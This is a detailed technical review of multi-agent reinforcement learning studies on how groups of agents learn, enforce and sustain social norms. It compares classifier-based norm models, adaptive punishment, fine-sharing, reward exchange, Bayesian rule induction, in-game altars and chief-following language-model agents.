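The red camp does worse than before until red covers two thirds of the field, and the green camp does worse until the change is complete, when it only gets back to where it started. An agent that learns by small adjustments would therefore tend to stay with blue even if nobody punished it for planting red. This makes it hard to tell how much of the stability comes from punishment rather than from the way berries grow. Vinitsky and colleagues did see a little drift in the mostly blue groups, which they tentatively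 attribute to the fact that no agent prefers blue.

Planting blue in a blue field speeds up growth for everybody, so the blue norm isn't a silly rule. It is arbitrary in a different sense, because a group needs to agree on some colour and can easily agree on the wrong one. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to human norms that preserve inefficient economic systems or discriminate against classes of people. They regard the possibility of bad norms as a strength of the CNM as a model of society. It is also a warning for engineers, and Vinitsky and colleagues accept that in some games their design might select only harmful or deeply unfair norms.

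*The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (2026) uses correlated equilibria to study how norms emerge. In a correlated equilibrium, a signal recommends an action to each player, and no player gains by ignoring the recommendation while the others follow it. A norm about which colour of berries to plant can work much like this signal, and following it can be worthwhile even for agents that would have chosen another colour.

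### What happens when the classifier keeps learning

The stable results all come from agents whose classifiers stopped learning partway through training. In Clean Up with Startup Problem, Vinitsky and colleagues also trained ten groups whose classifiers kept learning throughout. These groups' earnings rose sharply early on and then quickly declined. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest two reasons but say they could not establish which is right.

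Random zaps may teach the classifier to disapprove of cooperation. Free-riding falls quickly early in training, but agents still try random actions, including the zap. Once nearly everyone cooperates, nearly all of these zaps hit cooperators.

The balanced loss makes this more plausible because it trains the classifier to flag any situation in which agents zap at least as often as average. Suppose free-riders have disappeared and the next 1,000 opportunities to zap all involve cleaners, half at the river and half in the orchard. If random zaps hit six cleaners at the river and four in the orchard, the average rate is 1 percent and the rate at the river is 1.2 percent. A classifier that fitted these numbers closely would flag cleaners at the river. Agents would then receive the equivalent of an apple for each cleaner they zapped there, and the small difference in rates would grow.

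The other possibility is catastrophic forgetting, in which the classifier loses what it learned about free-riding once the group has suppressed it. If a free-rider then appears and the classifier doesn't flag it, an agent that punishes the free-rider loses the equivalent of two apples. This penalty would discourage the punishment that had made free-riding rare, and free-riding could return.

If stray zaps cause the decline, cooperators should get zapped more often before earnings fall, and groups with a larger entropy bonus should decline sooner. If forgetting causes it, free-riders should return first and go unpunished. Mixing old entries from the record into each training batch would help against forgetting, but it wouldn't remove the stray zaps. Both problems could also occur together.

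The curve is an average over ten runs and does not show their spread, so it would look much the same whether every group declined gradually or each collapsed suddenly at a different time.

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* conjectures that norms among people become more stable with use, because each sanction adds to precedent and makes those who see it more likely to obey and enforce the norm. A CNM classifier that keeps learning trains on batches of recent events, so it has no comparable store of precedent. If forgetting does explain the decline, an agent that remembered old sanctions might behave more as the conjecture describes, and its classifier might not need to be frozen.

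### When to freeze, and what it costs

According to the main text of the CNM preprint, the classifiers in Allelopathic Harvest were frozen after 50 million steps, but the appendix gives 100 million. The difference matters because most of the change in planting happened in the first 100 million steps. The classifiers kept learning throughout this period if the appendix is right, but if the main text is right, they stopped halfway through and the groups finished settling down with fixed classifiers.

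Vinitsky and colleagues tried freezing the classifier at only one time in Allelopathic Harvest and at two in the other game (50 and 100 million steps), so it is unclear how sensitive the results are to the timing. In principle, the timing could determine which offences a group recognises. In the earlier invented example, the classifier flagged free-riders while they were common and began to flag planters of the unpopular colour only after free-riding had declined. If it froze before that change, agents would keep losing pseudo-reward for punishing those planters, and the group might never agree on a colour.

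Freezing also stops a group from revising its norm. If a group had settled on blue, its classifiers would still classify blue as approved, however much the group would gain from red. If the rules of the river game changed so that cleaning the other type of pollution produced more apples, a frozen classifier could still reward agents for zapping the first ones to switch. The agents' policies continue to learn, so they could eventually ignore this pseudo-reward if the apples were worth enough, but their classifiers would still reflect the old norm.

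The freeze therefore guarantees part of the stability seen in the experiments, since the classifier's standards cannot change after it. The agents' behaviour could still change, but it mostly didn't. In the run that fell back into free-riding, the classifiers had already stopped learning or were just about to, according to the appendix, so a fixed standard isn't always enough to prevent free-riding.

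Vinitsky and colleagues did not disturb their trained groups or give them unfamiliar partners, so the experiments show only that the norms last under the conditions in which they formed. Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano used a stricter kind of test in *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (2026). They disrupted an apple-harvesting game that had no sanctions and measured how far the group's results fell and how well they recovered, compared with an undisturbed run.

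### Private sanctions and weaker penalties

Vinitsky and colleagues ran two more variations in Clean Up with Startup Problem, again with ten runs each. In one, each classifier learned only from sanctions that its own agent had observed. These groups earned more than ordinary learners but less than groups with the public record. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that having fewer examples made the norm noisier and harder to learn. Agents that see different events may also reach different conclusions about what the group punishes. The classifiers evidently provide some benefit even without a public record, which matters where nobody could or would maintain one.

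In the other variation, the reward for a supported zap and the penalty for an unsupported one were both 0.9, instead of 1 and 2. An agent could now gain from an unsupported zap if it led to even one extra apple. An agent that zapped indiscriminately would gain pseudo-reward if its classifier supported more than half of its zaps, rather than more than two thirds as before. The agents earned slightly less than before, but still more than ordinary learners.

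This suggests that the design doesn't depend on a heavy penalty for going against the group. It doesn't isolate the effect of the ratio, because the absolute penalty also fell by more than half. It also doesn't show whether a much weaker reward would be enough.

### Norms that change when the group does better

Other researchers have studied groups that keep revising their norms. Yaman, Leibo and colleagues (2022), in *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning*, simulated groups on a ten-by-ten grid with one individual per cell. At each step, every individual chooses a role, such as hunter or cleaner. It keeps a running estimate of the reward from each role and usually picks the role with the highest estimate. Its eight neighbours then reward or punish it for its choice.

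The group's norm is a table whose entries set how much an individual in one role gives to, or takes from, a neighbour in another. Sanctions only move reward between individuals, so punishment doesn't reduce the group's total, whereas a second zap in the CNM games destroys 10 points. Individuals also can't choose whether to sanction, because the table determines this. Yaman and colleagues justify this by assuming a further norm that obliges everyone to sanction as the group does. That assumption removes the second-order free-rider problem.

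The table starts out random. The simulation repeatedly makes a small change to it, lets the individuals learn their roles under the new version, and keeps the change if it raises the group's score:

score = *R* − λ × (number of rules),

where *R* is the average payoff and λ sets a penalty for complexity. With λ at 0.2, a rule survives only if it adds at least 0.2 to the average payoff.

In one of the two games, individuals maintain a settlement. Hunting earns more reward than foraging but needs several hunters close together. Cleaners remove waste that would spoil their neighbours' food, and soldiers protect their neighbours from raids, but neither role earns any reward by itself. Without sanctions, everyone becomes a forager. When waste was the only threat, one norm that emerged was for hunters to take 1.45 from each neighbouring forager and give 0.60 to each neighbouring cleaner.

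The sanctions work because they give cleaners a fairly large reward for work that otherwise earns none, while leaving hunters better off than if no one cleaned. A cleaner surrounded by eight successful hunters receives 4.8 per step, and each hunter gives up 0.60 of the 6 it earns from hunting. If no one nearby cleaned, waste would eventually build up enough to cancel the whole 6.

In the other game, herders share a pasture where grass never grows back on patches that have been stripped bare. Selfish individuals all learn to graze greedily and soon ruin the pasture. In some versions, sanctions led part of the group to become workers, even though their work did nothing for the grass. Workers don't graze, and each occupies a cell that a herder would otherwise have used, so they still protect the pasture.

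Yaman and colleagues tested five versions of each game and ran each version 30 times. They compared the groups with a computer search that assigned everyone's role directly. Groups with sanctions came closer to the search's best result than any other learning groups did. They also did better than groups of altruists, whose members tried to maximise their neighbours' payoffs.

This procedure selects norms by their results, whereas a CNM classifier learns what the group punishes, regardless of whether that punishment benefits anyone. A rule in the table also applies to the whole group at once, so changing the rule could move everyone from a blue field to a red one without the long period in which a gradual switch makes both camps worse off.

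However, something outside the individuals has to measure the whole group's payoff and impose the better table on all its members. Yaman and colleagues interpret this as competition between groups with different cultures, although they simulate only one group at a time. They also stress that individuals must not be free to change the norm or opt out of sanctioning, because otherwise norms could not get anyone to take on the unpaid roles.

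Even with these advantages, the search often failed. In two of the five versions of the pasture game, only 4 and 7 of the 30 runs with a complexity penalty found norms that kept the pasture alive. The penalty may be partly responsible, since deleting a rule raises the score immediately, while adding a useful rule may not raise it until the group has another rule to go with it.

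## Punishment guided by a detector of harm to oneself

Tang and colleagues published Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation (APC) in May 2026. In APC, each agent learns which actions of the others lower its own reward, and fines the agents that take them. APC doesn't need the CNM's record of sanctions or the measure of group welfare that Yaman and colleagues used to select norms.

### Predicting the most harmful action

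Before an APC agent trains its policy, it trains a detector, a network that assesses one other agent at a time. The detector receives its owner's observation and the actions of everyone else, and outputs a probability for each action that the other agent could take. Training pushes it towards the actions that would hurt its owner most, by maximising the average of

−*r* + κ*H*.

*r* is the owner's reward in the same step, excluding fines, and *H* is the entropy of the probabilities, which is highest when they are all equal. The entropy term keeps the detector from putting all its probability on the worst action. The best output makes each action's probability proportional to exp(−*r*/κ), so more harmful actions get higher probabilities.

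In the Coin Game, two agents collect coins of two colours, one colour for each agent. An agent earns 1 point for any coin it collects, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. If one of an agent's four possible moves takes a coin of the other's colour, an ideal detector with κ at 1 gives that move a probability of 0.71 and each of the others about 0.10. An action counts as defection if its probability is above chance, which is 0.25 with four moves.

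Because the probabilities add up to 1, they can't all be above chance, so at least one action always goes unpunished. Punishment can't change what the detector counts as harmful, because *r* doesn't include fines and the detector stops learning before the policy starts to train. A CNM classifier, by contrast, learns from the same punishment it encourages.

An agent guided only by its own losses has no reason to punish harm that falls only on others, which excludes much of the third-party punishment that Hadfield and Weingast consider essential to norms. Agents with different tastes may also disagree about what is harmful. In Allelopathic Harvest, planting green eventually helps one group and hurts the other, so even a perfect detector wouldn't help them agree on a colour. The detector would probably also miss a free-rider in Clean Up, because the objective counts only the reward in the same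 step and free-riding reduces the harvest much later.

### How much to punish, and how often

When an APC agent punishes, the target loses *w*δ and the punisher loses *wc*. The designer sets the full fine δ and cost *c*. The weight *w* is the probability that the detector gave to the target's action, divided by the highest probability it gave to any action. Tang and colleagues tested this in a version of the pot game where players could also contribute 0.1 or 0.2 of their unit. The weight was 1 for contributing nothing, 0.79 for contributing 0.1, 0.70 for 0.2 and 0 for the whole unit.

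These weights are sensible, but they measure harm relative to the worst available action. If none of four actions matters but small errors make the detector output 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24, the first action still draws the full fine. The detector therefore has to be accurate even when the choice of action makes no difference.

How often an agent punishes depends on whether punishment has worked. The agent divides time into windows and records how often each of the others defects in each one. Punishment in a window counts as ineffective if defection didn't fall compared with the previous window, or stayed close to its past average. If defection is already very rare, punishment counts as effective because it may be keeping defection rare. The probability of punishing a defection is then

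*p* = 1 − (share of past windows in which punishment was ineffective).

The first windows count as effective by default, so agents begin by punishing every defection they detect. Against an opponent that always defects, the probability of punishing falls to a half, then a third, then a quarter, and reaches a tenth after about ten windows. In tests against fixed opponents, APC agents punished defectors heavily at first and then mostly stopped, and they did not punish cooperators.

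### Results in four games

Tang and colleagues tested APC in four games on small grids, with five training runs for each result. They set the fine equal to the reward the punisher loses and chose its size to offset the gain from defecting.

| Game | Agents | Dilemma | Fine and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | 2 | Taking the other agent's coin earns 1 point, and the other agent loses 2 | 1.1 |
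| Snowdrift | 4 | Clearing snow gives everyone 6 points, but the agent that clears it loses 4 | 2.1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | A lone hunter can get a hare worth 1 point; at least two are needed for a stag worth 10 shared points | 0.4 |
| Foraging | 12 | A few agents can eat forbidden berries worth 4 points, which permanently lowers common berries from 3 points to 1 | 0.7 |

In the Stag Hunt, for example, three fines of 0.4 add up to slightly more than the hare is worth. The designers therefore used their knowledge of the payoffs to set the fines, even though the agents had to discover for themselves which actions were harmful.

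APC agents learned fastest or earned the most reward in every game. The strongest baseline was D3C, in which agents learn to mix their rewards with those of others. D3C also solved the Coin Game, though more slowly than APC. Its agents often waited too long to hunt stags, and they did worse than ordinary learners in Foraging. LOLA, whose agents take account of how their partners learn, and SI, whose agents earn a reward for influencing others, made some progress in the Coin Game and learned to clear snow. Another baseline, which trained a separate punishing network to maximise the whole group's reward, also failed to learn useful punishment.

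The researchers then disabled parts of the design. They replaced the trained detector with an untrained one, or fixed the probability of punishing at 1. The table gives the group's reward:

| Game | Full APC | Untrained detector | Probability fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | 24.63 | 0.01 | 24.62 |
| Snowdrift | 119.62 | 31.80 | 119.46 |
| Stag Hunt | 18.96 | 0.01 | 18.96 |
| Foraging | 439.28 | 60.65 | 438.76 |

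The detector is clearly essential. In the Stag Hunt, agents with an untrained detector caught almost nothing, not even hares. The Coin Game score is harder to interpret. Agents that take every coin regardless of colour also end up near zero, because half of their coins add 1 point to the group's total and the other half subtract 1.

Fixing the probability made almost no difference. Tang and colleagues' explanation is that APC agents soon stop defecting when they train together, so there is little left to punish. The measure would also hide most of the benefit, because it leaves out both fines and the reward agents give up to punish. The adaptive probability matters more against opponents that don't respond, where agents without it kept giving up reward to punish.

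### How two agents came to punish everything

Tang and colleagues also trained CNM agents in the Coin Game. Both eventually punished every action, and neither learned to collect coins.

This state can sustain itself. If both agents always punish, the record contains only disapproval, so the classifiers predict disapproval everywhere and every punishment earns the pseudo-reward. An agent that stopped punishing would lose the pseudo-reward and gain nothing. The punishment also doesn't encourage better behaviour, because an agent gets the same penalty whether it takes the right coin, the wrong coin or none.

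The Coin Game makes such a collapse more likely than the games for which Vinitsky and colleagues designed the CNM. In those games, an agent's colour shows what work it has done, but in the Coin Game agents keep the same colour whichever coins they take. A classifier that can't recognise offenders tends to support either all punishment or none. The Coin Game also has only two agents, so each agent's decisions make up half of the record, and an agent that punishes a lot pushes its own classifier towards supporting more punishment. In a group of sixteen, each agent's decisions would make up about a sixteenth of the record.

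The balanced loss that Vinitsky and colleagues used should work against the collapse. Suppose agents punish at 90 percent of opportunities in one situation and 80 percent in another, and both situations are equally common. The average is 85 percent, so an ideal balanced classifier supports punishment only in the first situation, and agents lose pseudo-reward for punishing in the second. With the ordinary loss, the classifier supports punishment in both, so agents have a reason to punish at the remaining opportunities too. Tang and colleagues don't specify the loss or the size of the pseudo-reward in their version.

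It isn't entirely clear which model they tested. They cite Yaman and colleagues for the CNM, but that model has no classifier. Their description of pseudo-rewards fits the design by Vinitsky and colleagues much better, so the citation is probably a mistake. They were also developing a competing method, so they had little reason to tune this baseline carefully. The result is good evidence that a design of this type can collapse, but weak evidence about how often the original would collapse.

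### A proof in which the cost cancels out

Tang and colleagues also offer a proof that APC agents converge to cooperation in the pot game. With five players, contributing a unit loses a player 0.4, and keeping it draws a fine of δ from each of the other four. Contributing instead of keeping therefore changes a player's expected reward by

−0.4 + 4δ,

which is positive if δ is above 0.1. The player's expected spending on punishment appears in the reward for contributing and in the reward for keeping, so it cancels out.

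It cancels because APC agents don't choose whether to punish. Their policy determines only whether they contribute, while the detector and the formulas determine whom they fine, how often and how much. An agent that could choose would have good reason to stop punishing. In the main experiment, the fine and the cost of imposing it are both 0.7. If everyone contributed half the time, a player would spend 1.4 units per round on punishing, which is more than the one unit it starts with. A single fine of 0.7 is enough to make keeping the unit unprofitable, so each player would do best to leave the fining to someone else.

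This is the second-order free-rider problem, and APC removes it by assumption, as Yaman and colleagues openly do in their model. Tang and colleagues object to designs that reward agents for punishing, but their own agents are designed to punish even at a loss.

The experimental results don't fully match the proof. Tang and colleagues tested fines and costs from 0 to 1.4 in steps of 0.1. With a fine of 0.3 or more, agents fully cooperated at every cost. With a fine of 0.2, twice what the proof requires, they did so only when the cost was 0.4 or less. The researchers describe the results as highly consistent with the proof, and attribute the failures to weak deterrence combined with a high cost that hinders learning. But according to the proof, a fine of 0.2 is a sufficient deterrent at any cost.

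The adaptive probability may explain part of the gap. The proof assumes that everyone punishes every defection. If they do so with probability *p*, contributing earns more than defecting only if 4*p*δ is above 0.4. A fine of 0.2 therefore no longer deters defection once *p* falls below a half, and a fine of 0.3 once it falls below a third. A high cost could lower *p* indirectly. It makes rewards noisier, since a player's spending on punishment depends on what the others do, and noise slows learning. If defection then declines too slowly, agents judge their punishment ineffective and punish less. Repeating the experiment with *p* fixed at 1 would test this explanation.

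### Fines that go to the punisher

One of the baselines, LPOLA, gives agents a reason to punish by letting them keep the fine. *Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents* (Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien, 2021) introduced it to solve the second-order problem. At each step, the simulation pairs agents at random. Each agent picks its own action and, without seeing its partner's choice, one action to penalise. If the partner takes that action, the punisher collects the fine from the partner.

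In the paper's Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 1 if both cooperate, and a lone defector gets 1.5. A fine of 2 reduces the lone defector's payoff to −0.5 if its partner penalises defection. Pairs of agents reached full cooperation after about 500 of 4,000 steps. In a public goods game with 32, 64 or 128 agents, more than 90 percent came to cooperate.

LPOLA rewards agents for guessing correctly, however, and in a cooperative group the easiest action to guess is cooperation. At the end of training with 64 agents and a fine of 160, the average group looked like this:

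| Agents | Own action | Action they penalised |
|---|---|---|
| About 50 | Cooperate | Defect |
| About 10 | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| About 4 | Defect | Cooperate |

A cooperator that penalises cooperation collects the fine from 59 of its 63 possible partners, about 150 points per step on average, while one that penalises defection collects it from only four, about 10 points per step. Defecting was still unprofitable, because about 79 percent of a defector's partners fined it, compared with 22 percent for a typical cooperator. But the 50 agents that enforced cooperation would each have earned far more by penalising cooperation instead.

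The agents may have failed to switch because they had almost stopped exploring. Schmid and colleagues reduced random actions to nearly zero during training, and suggest that this may be why two-player games settled on cooperation despite having no stable equilibrium. Cooperation might not last if the agents kept trying alternatives. The unjustified fines would not show directly in the group's total reward, because each fine only moves points between agents.

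In the experiments by Tang and colleagues, LPOLA did worse than ordinary learners in every game except the Coin Game. They report that its agents pursued the rewards for punishing and neglected the games. The rewards thus motivated agents to punish but did little to direct that punishment at defectors.

### Incentives that follow the rewards

APC and LPOLA both need a fine of the right size. In the Coin Game, a fine of 1.1 deters an agent from taking a coin worth 1. If all the game's rewards doubled, the same fine would be too small, though the dilemma would be the same. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with DRIVE, a design with no fixed fine.

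When a step goes at least as well as an agent expected, the agent sends its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts that reward from its own average reward over the current stretch of training and sends back the difference. The sender then adds the lowest difference it receives to its reward. Each neighbour subtracts the lowest difference it has calculated from its own reward, so a neighbour that has done badly gains reward when the sender loses it.

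In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and its victim −3. If the victim's average is also −3, the difference is −3, so the defector ends with −3 and the victim with 0. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does.

The payoffs swap completely only if the victim has been doing badly for some time. After a long period of cooperation, the victim's average payoff is still close to −1, so a lone defector ends the step with about −1, the same as it would get by cooperating. DRIVE therefore strongly discourages repeated exploitation but hardly discourages a single defection. Altmann and colleagues chose the average so that agents would respond to persistent exploitation rather than to one unlucky step.

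Doubling all rewards doubles the differences, and raising all rewards by the same amount leaves the differences unchanged. The researchers tested this in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two versions of the Coin Game and a harvest game with 12 agents, with 20 runs for each method. They made rewards grow up to fivefold, shrink towards zero, jump in steps or oscillate. Cooperation among DRIVE agents barely changed, apart from brief dips when the oscillating rewards came close to zero.

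MATE, a method in which agents exchange tokens of fixed value, did about as well as DRIVE in the Coin Games and the harvest game when rewards stayed constant. When rewards changed, it nearly always did worse, and sometimes did worse than ordinary learners. Its token was worth 1, the minimum that the Prisoner's Dilemma above requires, so any increase in the payoffs made the token too small. Inequity aversion, the method behind Hughes and colleagues' envious agents, never did better than ordinary learners in the Coin Games with changing rewards.

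DRIVE removes the need to choose a fine, but it builds reward exchange into each agent's design. Its theoretical results assume that all agents take part and report truthfully. Agents also have to tell their neighbours how much reward they receive, which CNM agents can keep private.

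## Explicit rules and shared authorities in place of a private classifier

Unlike agents that punish only what harms them, CNM agents can agree on a berry colour, but each stores its version of the norm in a frozen neural network that nobody can read. Three designs from 2024 instead put the classification in a list of written rules, on an object in the middle of the field, or in a chief's announcements.

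### Inferring rules from what others do

The agents in Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) assume that the group shares some rules and only have to learn which ones. The candidates come from a fixed list of 68 rules in a small formal language, made up of 31 prohibitions and 37 obligations. One prohibition bans taking apples from someone else's territory. Most of the obligations are tied to a role. For example, a cleaner must clean the river within 20 steps of finding it more than 30 percent polluted. Some candidates are absurd, such as a ban on moving while facing east.

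The game combines parts of commons harvest, Clean Up and a third Melting Pot game about territory. Each agent's appearance shows whether it is a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian". The learner sees the whole map and every agent's actions, and it plans with a reasonably accurate model of the environment.

For each rule, the learner calculates how likely the others' latest actions would be with the rule and without it. It assumes that the others pursue their own reward, lose 1 point for breaking a rule, and choose an action of value *Q* with a probability proportional to exp(*Q*). It then uses Bayes' theorem to update its belief that the rule is in force.

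Suppose the learner watches an agent standing next to an apple in someone else's territory. Taking the apple is worth 1 point and walking on is worth 0, and nothing else matters. If there is a rule against taking it, the cost of 1 point cancels the value of the apple, so both actions are equally likely:

| | Takes the apple | Walks on |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Rule against taking it | 0.50 | 0.50 |

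The learner starts by giving each rule a probability of 0.05. If the agent walks on, this becomes

(0.05 × 0.50) / (0.05 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.27) = 0.089.

Ten such observations in a row bring the probability above 0.95, the level at which the learner starts to obey the rule. If the agent takes the apple instead, the probability falls only from 0.05 to 0.035, because the learner expects even agents with the rule to break it half the time. In this example, the probability would eventually rise even if the others broke the rule three times in five.

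The agents in these experiments do not punish each other. Each agent complies because its designers gave it a built-in penalty for breaking a rule it believes in. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan argue that the motive matters less for machines, since designers can often build it in. They suggest that later versions could treat punishment as an ordinary action, a learned policy or an obligation. Their design therefore replaces the CNM's classifier but offers no new explanation of why an agent would punish.

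### Fast learning, and too many rules

In the main experiment, one learner joined three experienced agents that followed five rules. It learned most of the rules within 300 steps, except a farmer's duty to pay a cleaner in apples, in which its average confidence reached only 0.4. Farmers had to run after their cleaner to pay, and when they failed to pay, the learner often inferred that they didn't have to.

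The learner also adopted many rules that nobody was following. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan report these averages over 13 runs:

| Part of the episode completed | Share of the five real rules learned | Share of learned rules that were real |
|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 50 percent | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 75 percent | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| 100 percent | 0.83 | 0.32 |

By the end, a typical learner had found about four of the five real rules and had also inferred roughly nine that weren't real. Some of the extra rules are harmless. For example, a cleaner that has to act at 30 percent pollution also satisfies a duty to act at 40 percent. The learner evaluates each rule separately, so it can't dismiss the second as a by-product of the first. Others come from coincidences. Learners concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55 percent polluted, because the cleaners never let it get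 that dirty.

An agent that only complies with extra rules mostly wastes its own opportunities. If the researchers added punishment, an agent could also enforce these rules against others who don't recognise them, so the low share of real rules would matter much more.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan say their method needs orders of magnitude less experience than model-free learning, in which agents adjust their behaviour by trial and error without a model of the world. They compare their 300 steps with the "millions" in earlier research, including the CNM, but they didn't run the methods on the same task. Agents in the earlier research also had to learn to move, aim and find food from pixels, while the group formed a norm from nothing. The Bayesian learner started with a model of the world, a short list of possible rules that included the right ones, and three agents that already followed those rules.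 It almost certainly needs less experience, but much of the difference probably comes from these advantages. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan acknowledge that it also needs more computation per step.

With all five rules in force, the group's total reward kept rising and few apple fields dried up, whereas many dried up quickly without rules. Cleaning duties helped the most. The ban on picking apples in sparse patches had little effect, possibly because the apples agents gave up offset those they gained later.

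### Rules that outlast the members

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also tested whether rules survive when agents are replaced. They started with six agents, two in each role, and three of the six knew the rules. Each agent lived for a fixed number of steps. When one died, a newcomer took over its role and again started with a probability of 0.05 for every rule. Every ten steps, each agent drew a new set of rules to follow and was more likely to include those it believed in more strongly, instead of waiting for a belief to reach 0.95.

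The ban on taking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but obligations died out even when agents lived for 600, twice as long as a single learner had needed to learn most of them. One reason is that a new cleaner could learn its duties from only one other agent, while every agent demonstrated the prohibitions.

The repeated draws probably made this worse. Suppose a cleaning trip spans two draws and the cleaner gives the duty a probability of 0.5. It sets out half the time but finishes only a quarter of the time, because it abandons the trip if the second draw leaves out the duty. A newcomer then sees less cleaning than the cleaner's belief would suggest, forms a weaker belief, and cleans even less. This kind of instability couldn't appear in the CNM experiments, which kept the same agents throughout.

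Rules also emerged in groups of three learners that started without any. In 8 of 13 runs, the agents came to believe the useful rule that egalitarians must clean the river at 30 percent pollution. In 6 runs, they came to believe the pointless rule that nobody may move while facing east. (The appendix prints these frequencies as 0.61 and 0.46 percent, but they match 8/13 and 6/13, so the percent signs are presumably a mistake.) An agent that tries out a pointless rule gives the others evidence for it, and the built-in penalty for breaking rules then keeps everyone following it. *Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare* (2024) adapts the method to medical settings and adds an external check, called "practice verification", because the original method can settle on useless or irrational rules.

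### An altar in the berry field

Trivedi, Chandak and colleagues (2024), in *Altared Environments*, used ordinary reinforcement learners and displayed the rule in the environment. In their version of Allelopathic Harvest, a three-by-three-cell "altar" in the middle of the map shows a red berry. When an agent steps on the altar, the image goes into a memory slot in the agent's observations.

The agents don't know what the altar means, but they can learn from the payoffs, which reward punishment in line with it. An agent loses 10 points if it zaps a red agent, meaning one that last planted red. It gains 10 if it zaps an agent of any other colour, including one that has been eating without planting. The target loses 10 either way. An agent therefore gains points overall from zapping if more than half of its targets aren't red. As in the poisonous berry game, the researchers chose both the norm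 and the reward for enforcing it.

They compared three conditions:

| Condition | Altar | Punisher's payoff | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free sanctioning | No | 0 for any hit | No dominant colour |
| Hidden rule | No | +10 if correct, −10 if not | Over 95 percent of the field in one colour |
| Altar | Yes | +10 if correct, −10 if not | Over 95 percent of the field in one colour, and the highest reward |

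The reward compared here counts berries and the points agents lose when zapped, but not the payoffs for punishing. *Altared Environments* reports that groups with an altar had more red in their fields at every stage of training. After 400 training iterations, most agents with an altar had stopped free-riding and planting other colours, while several agents in the hidden-rule condition had not. Incorrect zaps declined in both conditions. Correct zaps kept increasing in the altar condition, but agents with the hidden rule mostly stopped punishing once the field was red.

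Trivedi and colleagues suggest that the agents learned to connect the altar with the payoffs. This is hard to confirm because the altar always showed red. The memory slot could only be empty or red, so agents could learn nothing from it about whom to zap that they couldn't learn from the payoffs alone. The rule "zap anyone who isn't red" works equally well with and without an altar. The altar may have helped in some other way, perhaps as a landmark. The difference may instead be due to chance, which is hard to rule out because the paper doesn't state how many times the researchers trained each condition.

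They did not change what the altar shows and leave that to later research, along with conflicting or unreliable altars. They expect agents that can read an altar to adapt quickly to a new one. The agents in this experiment probably wouldn't, because they never had a reason to learn that the altar's colour matters. If the altar turned green, they could keep zapping everyone who wasn't red.

Changing the approved colour from episode to episode during training would give agents a reason to read the altar. It would also be a better test of the altar's value, since agents without one would have to rediscover the colour every time. However, the bounty would have to change with the altar, or agents would lose points for enforcing the colour it shows.

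### Why it helps to follow the same announcement

*Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, 2024) uses correlated equilibrium to explain the value of a shared authority. Suppose two bystanders each decide whether to criticise people who pick apples or people who pick bananas. If they criticise the same group, the village settles on one crop and each bystander gains 2. If they criticise different groups, the village stays divided and each loses 1. When both choose at random, they agree half the time and each gains 0.5 on average.

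Now a chief announces every morning which crop to pick, and both bystanders criticise anyone who picks the other. Each bystander gains 2 a day. A bystander who ignores the chief while the other follows gets −1, so following the chief is a correlated equilibrium. The bystanders don't have to believe that the chief is wise or that the chosen crop is better.

The chief can also announce a different crop tomorrow, and both bystanders will switch at once. This could help a group stuck with blue berries, although replanting the field would still take time.

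Following any chief can be an equilibrium if everyone else follows the same one. If two chiefs announce different crops, the theory doesn't determine which chief to follow, and a newcomer has to learn this from the group. The example also assumes that each bystander benefits from joining in the punishment, since agents who learn from an announcement whom to punish still need a reason to do it.

### Learning which chief counts

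Sarkar and colleagues tested whether a newcomer can find the right authority by placing an agent based on the language model GPT-4 in a simulated farming village with up to five crops. One or more chiefs announce what to harvest. The other villagers follow fixed rules: they all obey the same chief or, in some cases where there is only one chief, all ignore that chief. Villagers punish with verbal criticism, which the newcomer can receive and give. The researchers told the newcomer only to "be a good citizen".

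The newcomer's normative module predicts whether the community and each chief would criticise an action. It then updates a trust weight for each chief with the weighted majority algorithm, which reduces the weight whenever the chief's view differs from the community's. If three chiefs each start with a weight of 1, each mismatch halves a chief's weight, and the villagers follow only one chief, then the other two each have a weight of 1/16 after four mismatches. The chief the villagers follow then has 89 percent of the total weight. The newcomer picks the crop that it expects to draw the least criticism. The language model writes the newcomer's criticism of others.

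Sarkar and colleagues measured how well the newcomer conformed once its behaviour had settled, which took four to eight rounds:

| Situation | With the module | Without the module |
|---|---|---|
| Villagers ignore the only chief | Follows the chief if there is one villager, but almost never if there are five | Often keeps following the chief |
| Villagers obey one of several chiefs | Picks the right crop at least 90 percent of the time | Often fails, especially with few villagers |

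The failure with a single villager is understandable, because the newcomer has only one critic to weigh against the chief. The results are fairly encouraging, but Sarkar and colleagues ran each test only three times, and the villagers never disagreed. The crops also had no payoffs. The prompt only told the agents that the village does better when everyone picks the same crop, so the experiment measures conformity rather than any gain from cooperation.

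It also shows little about whether these agents punish the right people. In a conversation in the appendix, the villagers complain that many people are rushing to pick apples, although all of them have just picked bananas. When one villager does pick apples, the others repeat the same complaint without mentioning him. Such criticism can still reveal the norm to a newcomer, but an agent has no incentive to comply if it hears the same criticism either way.

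### Comparing the designs

The three designs and the CNM differ in what agents have to learn and in what someone has to provide for them:

| | CNM classifier | Inferred rules | Altar | Chiefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 50 to 100 million steps before the freeze | Most rules within 300 steps | Most agents comply after 400 training iterations | Four to eight rounds |
| How to check the norm | Test the network on pictures | Read the probability of each rule | Look at the altar | See which chief has the most weight |
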